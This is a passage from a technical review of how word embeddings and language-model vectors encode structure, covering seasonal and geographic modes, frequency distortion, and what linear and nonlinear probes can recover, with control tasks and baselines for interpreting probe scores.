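where *K* depends only on how far apart the two peaks are. The translation symmetry that the theory of the month circle had to assume now follows from the fact that words have seasons.

The model also explains why the deletion had so little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal modes, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries, none larger than 2 in absolute value, so it cannot shift any eigenvalue by more than 24. With enough seasonal words in the vocabulary, the leading modes hardly change.

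Surprisingly few such words are enough. When Karkada and colleagues built a table from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month pairs, the months came out in the right order. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not work. They had chosen the seasonal words by ranking how strongly each word's vector lined up with those of particular months, so the test does not show how common such useful words are. Words chosen at random also improved the reconstruction, though more slowly.

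### Analogies and maps

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, had already found something similar for analogies. Using a web corpus of three billion words, they trained a new word2vec model for each relation, such as countries and their capitals. In the strictest test, they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list, then added other sentences to keep each word about as frequent as before.

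Average accuracy fell from 51.9% to 42.7% on a standard set of analogies and from 18.3% to 16.0% on a harder set. The loss varied considerably between relations. Accuracy on world capitals fell from 49.4% to 33.6%, while accuracy on nationalities, such as "Greece" and "Greek", fell only from 86.4% to 83.1%. Accuracy rose for one group of opposites, which included "before" and "after". Word frequency explained little of this variation, since its correlation with the size of the loss averaged only −0.08.

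In one analogy test after a milder deletion, Chiang and colleagues asked for the word that relates to Spain as Canberra relates to Australia. The nearest word was "Barcelona", followed by "Valencia", and "Madrid" came fifth. The rest of the corpus was enough to place Madrid among the large Spanish cities, but sentences that mention Madrid and Spain together seem to help identify it as the capital.

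The same reasoning explains why Karkada and colleagues found that low-dimensional word vectors reflected the map of US states more faithfully than high-dimensional ones. The count for any one pair of states includes chance fluctuations and associations unrelated to distance. The slowly varying geographic modes depend on many words, so errors in single pairs barely affect them. Extra dimensions add weaker modes, in which noise and unrelated associations make up a larger share. In the December example, a zero where the entry should be 0.5 acts like an extreme counting error, which the one-dimensional embedding mostly corrects and an exact copy would preserve.

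Leaving out weak modes can therefore make an embedding reproduce the counts less accurately but capture the regularities behind them better. However, it removes real exceptions along with errors. If two months really did appear together unusually rarely in text, a low-dimensional embedding would still place them as if they appeared together at the usual rate.

### Rare facts

Other words can make up for missing counts only when many of them share the pattern. A single fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, has much less indirect support. Evidence on how often a text must state such facts comes from language models, whose internal vectors depend on context, rather than from static word embeddings.

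Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 relations, each linking subjects to objects, such as Miles Davis to the trumpet. For each relation, they tested whether a single linear map could turn the model's vector for the subject into its vector for the object. They estimated the map from eight examples, then used it to edit a subject's vector and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar". They treated a relation as almost perfectly linear if the edit worked more than 90% of the time.

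Whether a relation was linear depended strongly on how often its subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. Relations were consistently linear once their pairs co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training made no difference. OLMo checkpoints trained on only 41 billion tokens (word pieces) already had linear maps for the relations that had passed the threshold. The quality of the map correlated more strongly with co-occurrence counts (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

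These thresholds come from correlations in three models, so they do not show that adding sentences to the training data would make a relation linear. Model size may matter too, since the smallest model needed the most examples.

A model can contain a fact even when the co-occurrence count falls below the threshold. Stars and the names of their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, but OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples. Edits with the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time, so a single linear map did not capture how the model retrieved this information.

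Merullo and colleagues also ran the analysis in reverse, using the quality of the linear maps and the model's accuracy and confidence to estimate how often an object appeared in the training data. About 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. Estimates based on accuracy and confidence alone were little better than guessing. The geometry of a model's vectors therefore contains some information about word frequency as well as meaning.

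### The narrow cone of skip-gram vectors

Word frequency should have little effect on a static embedding, because PMI divides it out, but skip-gram's training method complicates this. The optimal dot product in skip-gram is PMI minus log *k*, where *k* is the number of random words per real neighbour. With five random words, the optimum for an unrelated pair, which has a PMI of zero, is about −1.61. Since most pairs of words are unrelated, most dot products should be negative. The simplest way to make them negative is to give all the word vectors a component in one direction and all the neighbour vectors a component in the opposite direction.

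In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (2017), Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional embeddings for about 70,000 words on a sample of Wikipedia. Word vectors from across the frequency range all had a positive dot product with their average, so they occupied a narrow cone instead of spreading through the space. Almost all dot products between word vectors and neighbour vectors were negative. Raising the number of negative samples, the random words used in training, from 1 to 15 aligned the word vectors more closely with their average. GloVe vectors, which are trained without negative samples, did not form such a cone.

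The cone forms early in training. At first all dot products are close to zero, and each random word pushes a vector away about as strongly as the real neighbour pulls it closer. With five random words per real neighbour, the total push is about five times as strong as the pull until the two sets of vectors have moved apart.

The cone causes few problems for most uses. Mimno and Thompson removed the shared component by subtracting the average vector, then compared the resulting similarities with human ratings. The correlation rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on one standard test and fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on another. The cone mostly raises all the similarities together and changes their ranking little. However, a cosine similarity of 0.4, for example, has no fixed meaning, because unrelated words may score above zero by an amount that depends on a training setting.

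Assylbekov and Takhanov later found that neighbour vectors are copies of word vectors with the signs flipped in only half the dimensions. Their model sets the dot product equal to PMI and leaves out the log *k* term that produces the cone. Their finding and the earlier one can both hold if negative sampling separates word and neighbour vectors along one shared direction while the signs in the other directions split about evenly.

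### Frequency and cosine similarity

Word frequency also distorts similarity in other ways. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order and trained embeddings on the result. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its associations, so any two words should be equally similar on average. But in skip-gram, GloVe and FastText (a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words), words that occurred more than about 10,000 times tended to be highly similar to one another. The distortion appeared in all 78 combinations of training settings.

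The cone explains part of this distortion for skip-gram. In shuffled text, frequent words have a PMI close to zero in nearly every pair, so their vectors consist mostly of the shared component and point in similar directions. But this explanation does not apply with one random word per neighbour, because log *k* is then zero. Valentini and colleagues found the distortion at that setting too.

Noise in the counts is another likely cause. Two rare words might have an expected co-occurrence count of 0.1 in a shuffled corpus. If they co-occur once, which is ten times the chance rate, their entry in $M^\star$ is 1.64, and if they never co-occur, it is −2. For two words with an expected count of 10,000, chance typically changes the count by about 100, and the entry stays within about 0.01 of zero. Noise therefore gives rare words large random associations that scatter their vectors, but has almost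 no effect on frequent words.

The distortion can change the conclusions of research that uses embeddings to measure stereotypes. A common method subtracts a word's cosine similarity to "he" from its similarity to "she". Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word's frequency fell from about 12 million to 10,000. Random deletion should not change the associations of "he" relative to chance. In GloVe, "war" and "battle" went from male to female and scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" tended to score as male. Frequent words stayed close to whichever pronoun was more frequent. FastText was distorted differently, with every word appearing female once "he" was rare enough.

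*Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) tested the effect of frequency while holding the word itself constant. It used a series of artificial words that all stood for the same real word, each half as frequent as the one before. The direction of the vector changed gradually as the frequency fell.

Word frequency does not always distort similarity in the same direction. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that context-dependent vectors had lower cosine similarities for more frequent words, even after accounting for human judgments of similarity in meaning. The human judgments did not depend on frequency. A correction that works for one type of embedding could therefore make another worse.

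### Several senses in one vector

A static embedding gives "May" the month and "may" the verb a single vector, once the corpus is in lower case. The merging happens in the counts, before training starts. If a share *s* of the word's uses refer to the month, its co-occurrence with another word *j*, relative to chance, is a weighted average:

$$\frac{P(\text{may},j)}{P(\text{may})\,P(j)}=s\,r_{\text{month}}(j)+(1-s)\,r_{\text{verb}}(j)$$

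where each *r* is the ratio that the sense would have if it were a separate word. Suppose one use in five is the month, which appears near "April" at ten times the chance rate, while the verb appears there at exactly the chance rate. The merged ratio is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The entry in $M^\star$ drops from 1.64 for the month alone to 0.95 for the merged word. The word's associations with the other months shrink in the same way, and the verb adds associations of its own, so the vector moves off the circle.

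Adding dimensions cannot separate a word's senses, because even an exact copy of the table of counts would merge them into one entry. Separating them requires either labelling the senses before counting or using a model that tells them apart by the surrounding words.

Tests of the theory mostly avoid ambiguous words. Nava and Wyart filtered out ambiguous nouns, which reduced 17,566 candidates to 11,735 word-meaning pairs. The agreement they found between hierarchies and word vectors may therefore be weaker for the many common words with several senses.

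## What a linear probe can recover from an incomplete embedding

A linear probe can sometimes recover structure that appears to be missing from an embedding's geometry. Cosine similarity gives every coordinate the same weight, so a pattern with small coordinates barely affects it. A probe has its own weights and can amplify such a pattern if the vectors still contain it.

### Weak patterns and missing patterns

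In the four-dimensional season embedding, the weakest mode gives spring and autumn a coordinate of 0.27 and summer and winter a coordinate of −0.27. This coordinate contributes only 0.075 to each vector's squared length of 1, so it has little effect on similarity. But a linear probe can still separate spring and autumn from summer and winter by multiplying the coordinate by 3.65, which gives 1 or −1 for every season and an R² of 1.

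Amplifying a coordinate also amplifies its noise. If every coordinate has a random error of about 0.1, this probe's prediction is off by about 0.37. A probe for one of the stronger once-a-year modes, whose coordinates reach 0.67, needs a weight of only 1.5, so its error is about 0.15. A probe can therefore read weak patterns in principle, but it needs cleaner vectors or more training examples to do so.

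The three-dimensional embedding omits the weakest mode. None of the remaining coordinates correlates with the alternating pattern, so every linear probe has an R² of zero or less. A nonlinear probe can still recover the pattern by squaring the two once-a-year coordinates and subtracting one square from the other. The result is 0.45 for spring and autumn and −0.45 for summer and winter. This works because all four seasons have different vectors, whereas the two-dimensional embedding can give summer and winter the same vector.

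### Reading a position from a few waves

Karkada and colleagues worked out how accurately a linear probe can read a position, such as a date or a place, from an embedding that keeps only its strongest modes. Their Proposition 4 covers words spaced evenly around a loop, or over a grid whose opposite edges join. It assumes that the association between two words depends only on the distance between them, and that lower-frequency modes are stronger.

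Let *r* be the number of components the embedding keeps and *D* the number of dimensions of the position, which is one for a date and two for a place. Let ε² be the best probe's squared error as a share of the position's variance, which equals 1 − R². When there are many words,

$$\varepsilon^2(r)\le\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(\left(\frac{r}{V_D}\right)^{1/D}-\frac{\sqrt D}{2}\right)^{-1}$$

where $V_D$ is 2 for one dimension and π for two. For large *r*, this bound shrinks in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$. Halving it takes twice as many components for a date but four times as many for a place. Places need more because most waves on a map vary in both directions at once, and only waves that vary purely from north to south help to predict latitude.

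The strengths of the modes do not appear in the bound because the best probe's weights cancel them out. The strengths affect only which modes the embedding keeps.

In one dimension, the exact error follows from the Fourier series of *f*(*x*) = *x*, which writes the position between −1 and 1 as a sum of waves:

$$x=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x-\frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2}+\frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3}-\dots\right)$$

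The wave with *n* cycles accounts for 6/(π²*n*²) of the variance, which is 60.8% for the first wave, 15.2% for the second and 6.8% for the third. The embedding uses two components for each frequency, a sine and a cosine, but only the sine helps here. Two components therefore leave about 39% of the variance unexplained, four leave 24%, six leave 17% and twenty leave 6%. The error falls slowly because the position jumps from 1 back to −1 where the loop closes, and a sum of a few smooth waves reproduces a jump poorly.

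Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. For each number of components, they fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on 60 others, repeating this 100 times. As they added components, the error on the training years fell at a rate consistent with the prediction.

Historical years do not form a loop, so the proposition does not strictly apply to them. A linear probe should recover them more easily, because there is no jump. Under the same paper's formula for a period with two ends, the strongest mode alone accounts for about 95% of the variance if association falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) over half the period.

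The error on the test years instead rose to a sharp peak at 60 components, the number of training years, and then fell again. With 60 components, a probe can fit all 60 training years exactly, but this may require very large weights on faint components, which make its predictions for other years much worse. With more components, many sets of weights fit the training years, and the method used here picks the set with the smallest weights overall. Adding ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, removed the peak.

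The peak therefore reflects the number of training examples, and a larger training set would have moved it. Someone who tested only a 60-component embedding might have wrongly concluded that the vectors contained little information about dates.

### Circles and other curved features

The jump that slows the Fourier series' convergence also makes month numbers harder to predict. Suppose an embedding places the twelve months evenly on a circle, and a linear probe has to predict their numbers from 1 to 12. The best probe has an R² of 0.63. It predicts 5.5 for January and 7.5 for December, because they are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering. It predicts 10.2 for both September and October.

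Yet each month's position on the circle identifies it exactly. A nonlinear probe that computes the vector's angle recovers all twelve month numbers. Two linear probes can also recover them by predicting the sine and cosine of the month's position in the year, if a final step converts these into an angle. The single linear probe scores low because it fits a straight line to a cyclic quantity.

Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information puts a number on this difference. For a chosen family of predictors $\mathcal V$, it is

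$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that the family can achieve without seeing the vector *X*, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest it can achieve after seeing it. The variance of the numbers 1 to 12 is 11.9, so the circle provides linear predictors with R² times the variance, or 0.63 × 11.9 = 7.5 units of usable information. A family that can also compute angles gets all 11.9.

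Larger models can also contain information that a linear probe misses. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They replaced the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network, which reached about 95% accuracy. A linear probe on the same internal vectors reached only about 20%, which is still better than the roughly 1% expected from guessing.

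Results varied with the random starting weights. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs too. Saurez and colleagues argue that ordinary language models usually keep information in a linearly readable form because their output layer is linear. A nonlinear output layer removes that pressure. The argument covers only information that the model passes through a linear layer, so linear probes may still miss other information.

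A linear probe is enough to recover many properties. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to identify the spatial relation. The linear probes were almost perfect and performed as well as the nonlinear ones.

### What no probe can add

A more flexible probe can only use information that the vectors contain. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. If *g*(*X*) is anything computed from *X* alone, then

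$$I(Y;g(X))\le I(Y;X)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another when there is no limit on how it is decoded. Pimentel and colleagues applied this to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A language model computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors cannot contain more information about, say, the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. If different sentences always get different vectors, the vectors do not contain less information either.

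The same inequality applies to an embedding that has lost its weakest modes. Its vectors are a function of the full vectors, so removing modes can reduce the information they carry but never increase it.

Processing an embedding can, however, increase its usable information. In the three-dimensional season embedding, adding the difference of the two squares as a fourth coordinate adds no information, because it is computed from the existing coordinates, but it raises the R² of a linear probe for the alternating pattern from 0 to 1.

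In the strict sense of the inequality, a static word embedding is missing hardly anything if every word in the vocabulary has its own vector. The vector identifies the word, so a lookup table can map it to any fixed property of that word, such as the usual colour of a banana. But the table gets the colours from its training labels, and it cannot give the colour of a fruit missing from those labels. A useful test is to train a probe on some words, test it on others, and compare its score with suitable baselines.

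### New combinations of concepts

A probe can also classify every training example correctly and still fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. Each concept has its own direction, and a vector is the sum of its active concepts' directions, each multiplied by that concept's strength. The concepts are linearly represented, but a linear probe may still be unable to separate them.

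Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Let the directions of A, B and C be 120 degrees apart:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad C=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Suppose three concepts have strengths *a*, *b* and *c* between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. Their directions divide the plane into three sectors, one for each pair. A decoder can find the sector that contains a vector and then solve for the two strengths, so the embedding loses no information.

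Suppose a linear probe has to detect whether *a* is above 0.5, and its training data contain A only with B, and B with C. A probe that adds the first coordinate to 0.58 times the second returns *a* for the first pair and −*c* for the second, so with a threshold of 0.5 it makes no mistakes in training. But when A appears with C, the same probe returns *a* − *c*. If *a* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.6, it returns 0.3 and misses A. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe detects only a quarter of the cases in which *a* is above 0.5, and its overall accuracy on these pairs is 62.5%.

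More varied training data would only partly help. When A appears with C, the correct rule subtracts 0.58 times the second coordinate, and when A appears with B, it adds that amount. No single set of weights can do both, so even a probe trained on every combination would make errors.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on artificial data, with 50 to 10,000 concepts and random directions. When the target concept was active in training, the other active concepts all came from one half of the list, and at test time they all came from the other half. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

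With up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the new combinations. Sparse coding, which searches for a few active concepts whose directions add up to each vector, reached 0.92, even though it had to learn those directions from the data. Given the true directions, it reached about 0.97. The vectors therefore contained most of the information that the linear probes missed.

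Sparse coding's advantage over a linear probe depends on learning the right directions. With thousands of concepts, it no longer found them, and its accuracy dropped below the linear probe's. Sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative that trains a network to find the active concepts in one step, had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size.

In theory, the difference between linear and nonlinear decoding could be large in real models. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery requires roughly 920 dimensions and linear recovery roughly 20,000. Many language models have vectors of about 4,000 dimensions, between the two estimates. These estimates leave out constant factors, and nobody knows how many concepts a real model represents.

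The evidence from real models is much weaker. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%. None of these tasks included combinations of concepts that were absent from training, so the results do not show whether linear probes fail on new combinations in real text.

A linear probe transfers to new combinations when each concept changes the vector in a direction that the other concepts do not affect. In the three-concept example, adding C moves the vector partly backwards along A, which misleads the probe. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a version of the converse. The proof covers concepts with two values each, such as present or absent, and linear probes trained by the usual method. Suppose such probes give the right answers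 for all combinations, and the same probabilities whichever permitted set of examples they were trained on. Then each vector must be a sum of one part per concept, and different concepts must vary in directions at right angles to each other.

Uselis and colleagues found that this structure is only partly present in CLIP, its relative SigLIP, and DINO, an image model trained without captions. Models with more of it also did better on unseen combinations.

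### Too few informative examples

Sometimes a probe scores low because of its input texts. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tested probes that detect which social group a sentence mentions, such as men or women. The tests covered six language models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random sentence mentioning one group above a random sentence mentioning the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

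When every sentence named a group, the linear probe's AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. In a second test of the same models, only 30% of 300 sentences named a group. The rest used neutral words such as "person" and had random labels, and the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

Most of this drop follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the two groups are far apart in the embedding and the neutral sentences lie midway between them. The probe then ranks a pair of sentences correctly whenever at least one of them names a group, and it has to guess when both are neutral. With 30% informative sentences, both are neutral 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The highest possible AUC is therefore 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. Hai and Li derived a general formula that also covers groups closer together:

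$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max}=\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

Here α is the share of informative sentences, *s* is the distance between the groups relative to the spread within them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that the spread is Gaussian and equal in both groups. Under these assumptions, the same limit applies to nonlinear probes, because no decoder can recover the group from a sentence that contains no information about it. The remaining difference between 0.755 and the observed scores is probably due to the small training sets.

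The formula also implies that, with 300 test sentences, about 5–6% must be informative before a probe's score can be reliably distinguished from chance, however far apart the groups are. Below that share, a chance-level score does not show that the model lacks the information.

Hai and Li also studied a limit set by the shape of the embedding. If two groups lie on a sphere, how well a linear probe separates them depends on the straight-line distance between them, which cannot exceed the sphere's diameter, however far apart they are along the surface. A decoder that follows the surface should do better in theory. But in simulations with noise in every direction, nonlinear probes and a decoder given the true sphere did hardly better than linear probes. Curvature alone is therefore not enough reason to expect a nonlinear probe to recover more.

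Misleading training labels can also lower the score. In one experiment, Hai and Li selected training sentences so that gender was strongly correlated with whether the sentence described a profession or a personality trait. They tested the probe on sentences without that correlation. The AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.615. The size of the effect is uncertain because they drew only one training sample at each level of correlation, and the results at intermediate levels were noisy. But all the vectors came from the same model, so the drop cannot be due to information missing from the embedding.

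## How to tell what a probe score shows

A high probe score can be as misleading as a low one. The probe may have memorised its training labels, or the input may contain such strong clues that the model adds little. Researchers therefore compare the score with scores from the same kind of probe on other labels, vectors or examples.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether language models contain something like a map and a timeline. They collected news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of entertainment, all with known coordinates or dates. The places came from three datasets, covering the world, the US and New York City. They ran each name or headline through Meta's Llama-2 models and saved the internal vector at its last token. They then trained a linear probe with ridge regularisation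 to predict the coordinates or date from that vector.

On names outside the training set, probes for the largest model (70 billion parameters) reached an R² of 0.91 for world places, 0.86 for US places and about 0.83 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Nonlinear probes scored hardly any higher on any of the six datasets.

Gurnee and Tegmark also described how a probe could get such scores from a model that has no map. If the model has a separate direction for each country, a probe can add up these directions, weighting each by its country's average latitude, which it learns from its training labels. The probe then predicts Italy's average latitude for every Italian town and scores well, although the model represents only which country a town is in.

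### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their main example was labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. A language model could not have learned these labels in training, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

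They tested probes on vectors from ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task, but it could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

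ELMo's first two layers also rank differently by score and by selectivity. The first layer scored slightly higher (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in score may come from making the word itself easier to identify.

Pimentel and colleagues object that random labels make an unnatural task. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task gives it one label everywhere. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label, which would not work for real grammar.

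A control task is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's chain of reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control.

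A control that gives all places in a country the same random coordinates could test the country explanation for the Llama-2 scores. If a probe could predict those coordinates too, its success on the real ones would be weak evidence of a map. Hewitt and Liang's original control would not test this explanation. Memorising random labels for individual places does not help with new places, so the control probe would score about zero.

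### Static vectors for the same names

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used ridge regression, as Gurnee and Tegmark had, on their 39,585 world places and 37,539 historical figures, with the same split between training and test names. But he represented each name by the average of its words' static embeddings, which involves no processing of the name in context.

Averaged word vectors from GloVe, word2vec and fastText reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on places and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. The published scores for Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in the family, were 0.88 and 0.79. Word associations alone therefore accounted for a large part of the scores, though Llama-2 clearly did better.

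Most of the gain must come from later processing, because averaging Llama-2's own input embeddings over all of a name's tokens gave only 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death. Part of the gain may still come from combining tokens, since Llama-2 splits most names into several.

Averaged word vectors also cannot distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. To remove this handicap, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Training fits that vector to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. These entity vectors covered 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and he compared all the representations on those items:

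| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2 on year of death was too small to distinguish from chance. On places, the entity vectors matched the R² of Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller language model, but had twice its median error. R² gives extra weight to large errors, so Pythia's estimates must have been closer for most names but very far off for some.

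The comparison favours the entity vectors in two ways. A language model has to work out which place or person a name refers to, whereas each entity vector already belongs to the right one. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, the source of these datasets. The result therefore shows that fixed word associations can produce scores this high, but not that static vectors are as good as language models in general.

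Some of those associations are easy to recognise. Names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places had vectors closer to those of words such as "purdue" and "anaheim". Together, these words narrow down a place's longitude, although none of them is itself a longitude.

Barenholtz found similar results for claims about inner states. Averaged word vectors separated descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. The word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which all the language models could do. In stories whose writer had to avoid naming the character's emotion, word vectors identified the emotion from twelve options 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

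### Countries and centuries

To see what the probes had recovered, Barenholtz compared them with an oracle, a rule that is given the correct answer to part of the problem. The country oracle is given each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of the training places in that country. It predicts the same coordinates for Naples and Milan, yet it reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

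A similar oracle for centuries scores 1.00 after rounding. If deaths are spread evenly through a century, their standard deviation is about 29 years. Across the whole test set, which spans nearly 2,800 years, it is more than 450 years. Differences within centuries therefore make up less than half a percent of the variance, and a probe can ignore them with almost no loss in score.

Barenholtz then checked whether the probes ordered places correctly within each country and people within each century. He subtracted the group's average from both the predictions and the true values, and correlated what remained. Within countries, the correlations for Llama-2-7B were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no representation in this comparison had a correlation above 0.12. Llama-2's advantage in R² therefore came mostly from assigning places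 to the right country and people to the right century. Even an embedding with few dimensions tends to keep such broad distinctions.

However, the low correlations within countries partly reflect how the probe was trained. Nearly all the variance lies between countries, so a probe that minimises the total error uses its weights mainly to separate them. When Barenholtz removed everything from the Llama-2 vectors that a linear map could predict from a place's country and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Llama-2-7B therefore contains considerably more information about positions within countries than the original probe recovered. The same procedure for centuries raised the correlation only from 0.12 to 0.13.

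### Holding out whole groups

When place names are split at random into training and test sets, every test place has others from the same country in the training set. A stricter test leaves out an entire group. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time. For each held-out place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. A perfect probe scores 0 and random predictions score 0.5.

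For the 70-billion-parameter model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of the probe's training data. The probes usually placed a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has real spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. For New York City, holding out whole boroughs raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from random.

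Holding out a country still leaves its neighbours in the training set, so Barenholtz held out whole continents. All the representations then did worse than always predicting the average coordinates. Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.89 for both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Holding out blocks of death years hurt the language models less. Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia scored 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

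A linear probe can fail on a continent left out of its training data even when the embedding encodes location perfectly, so this failure is not strong evidence that the embedding lacks a map. Suppose an embedding places every longitude exactly on a circle, as word embeddings roughly do for months. A linear probe trained on longitudes spread evenly from 20° west to 150° east reaches an R² of 0.99 on that range, but it places a city at 100° west, roughly the longitude of Mexico City, at about 47° east. The error arises because the training labels covered only part of the circle, even though the vectors determine every longitude.

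Success on a held-out group is therefore more informative than failure. It rules out the simplest version of the country explanation, that the vectors contain only separate, unrelated country labels. Gurnee and Tegmark note that it does not rule out broader labels, such as regions that cross national borders.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, put such comparisons on a common scale. The method requires the researcher to choose three things: the target *T*, the full input *I*, and a simpler part or summary of the input, *O*. The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from *O*, and the ceiling is the highest it could reach from *I*:

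$$\rho_O^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad \rho_I^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Each fraction is the share of the target's variance that remains unexplained after seeing *O* or *I*. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom. A probe on the model's internal vectors recovers this share of the headroom:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{\text{probe's }R^2-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

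A share of 0 means the probe did no better than the simple input allows, and a share of 1 means it recovered everything the full input reveals. The share is negative if the probe falls below the floor.

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to carry out simulated meta-analyses. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect and gives more precise studies more weight. The ideal weight for study *i* is

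$$w_i=\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2+\tau^2}$$

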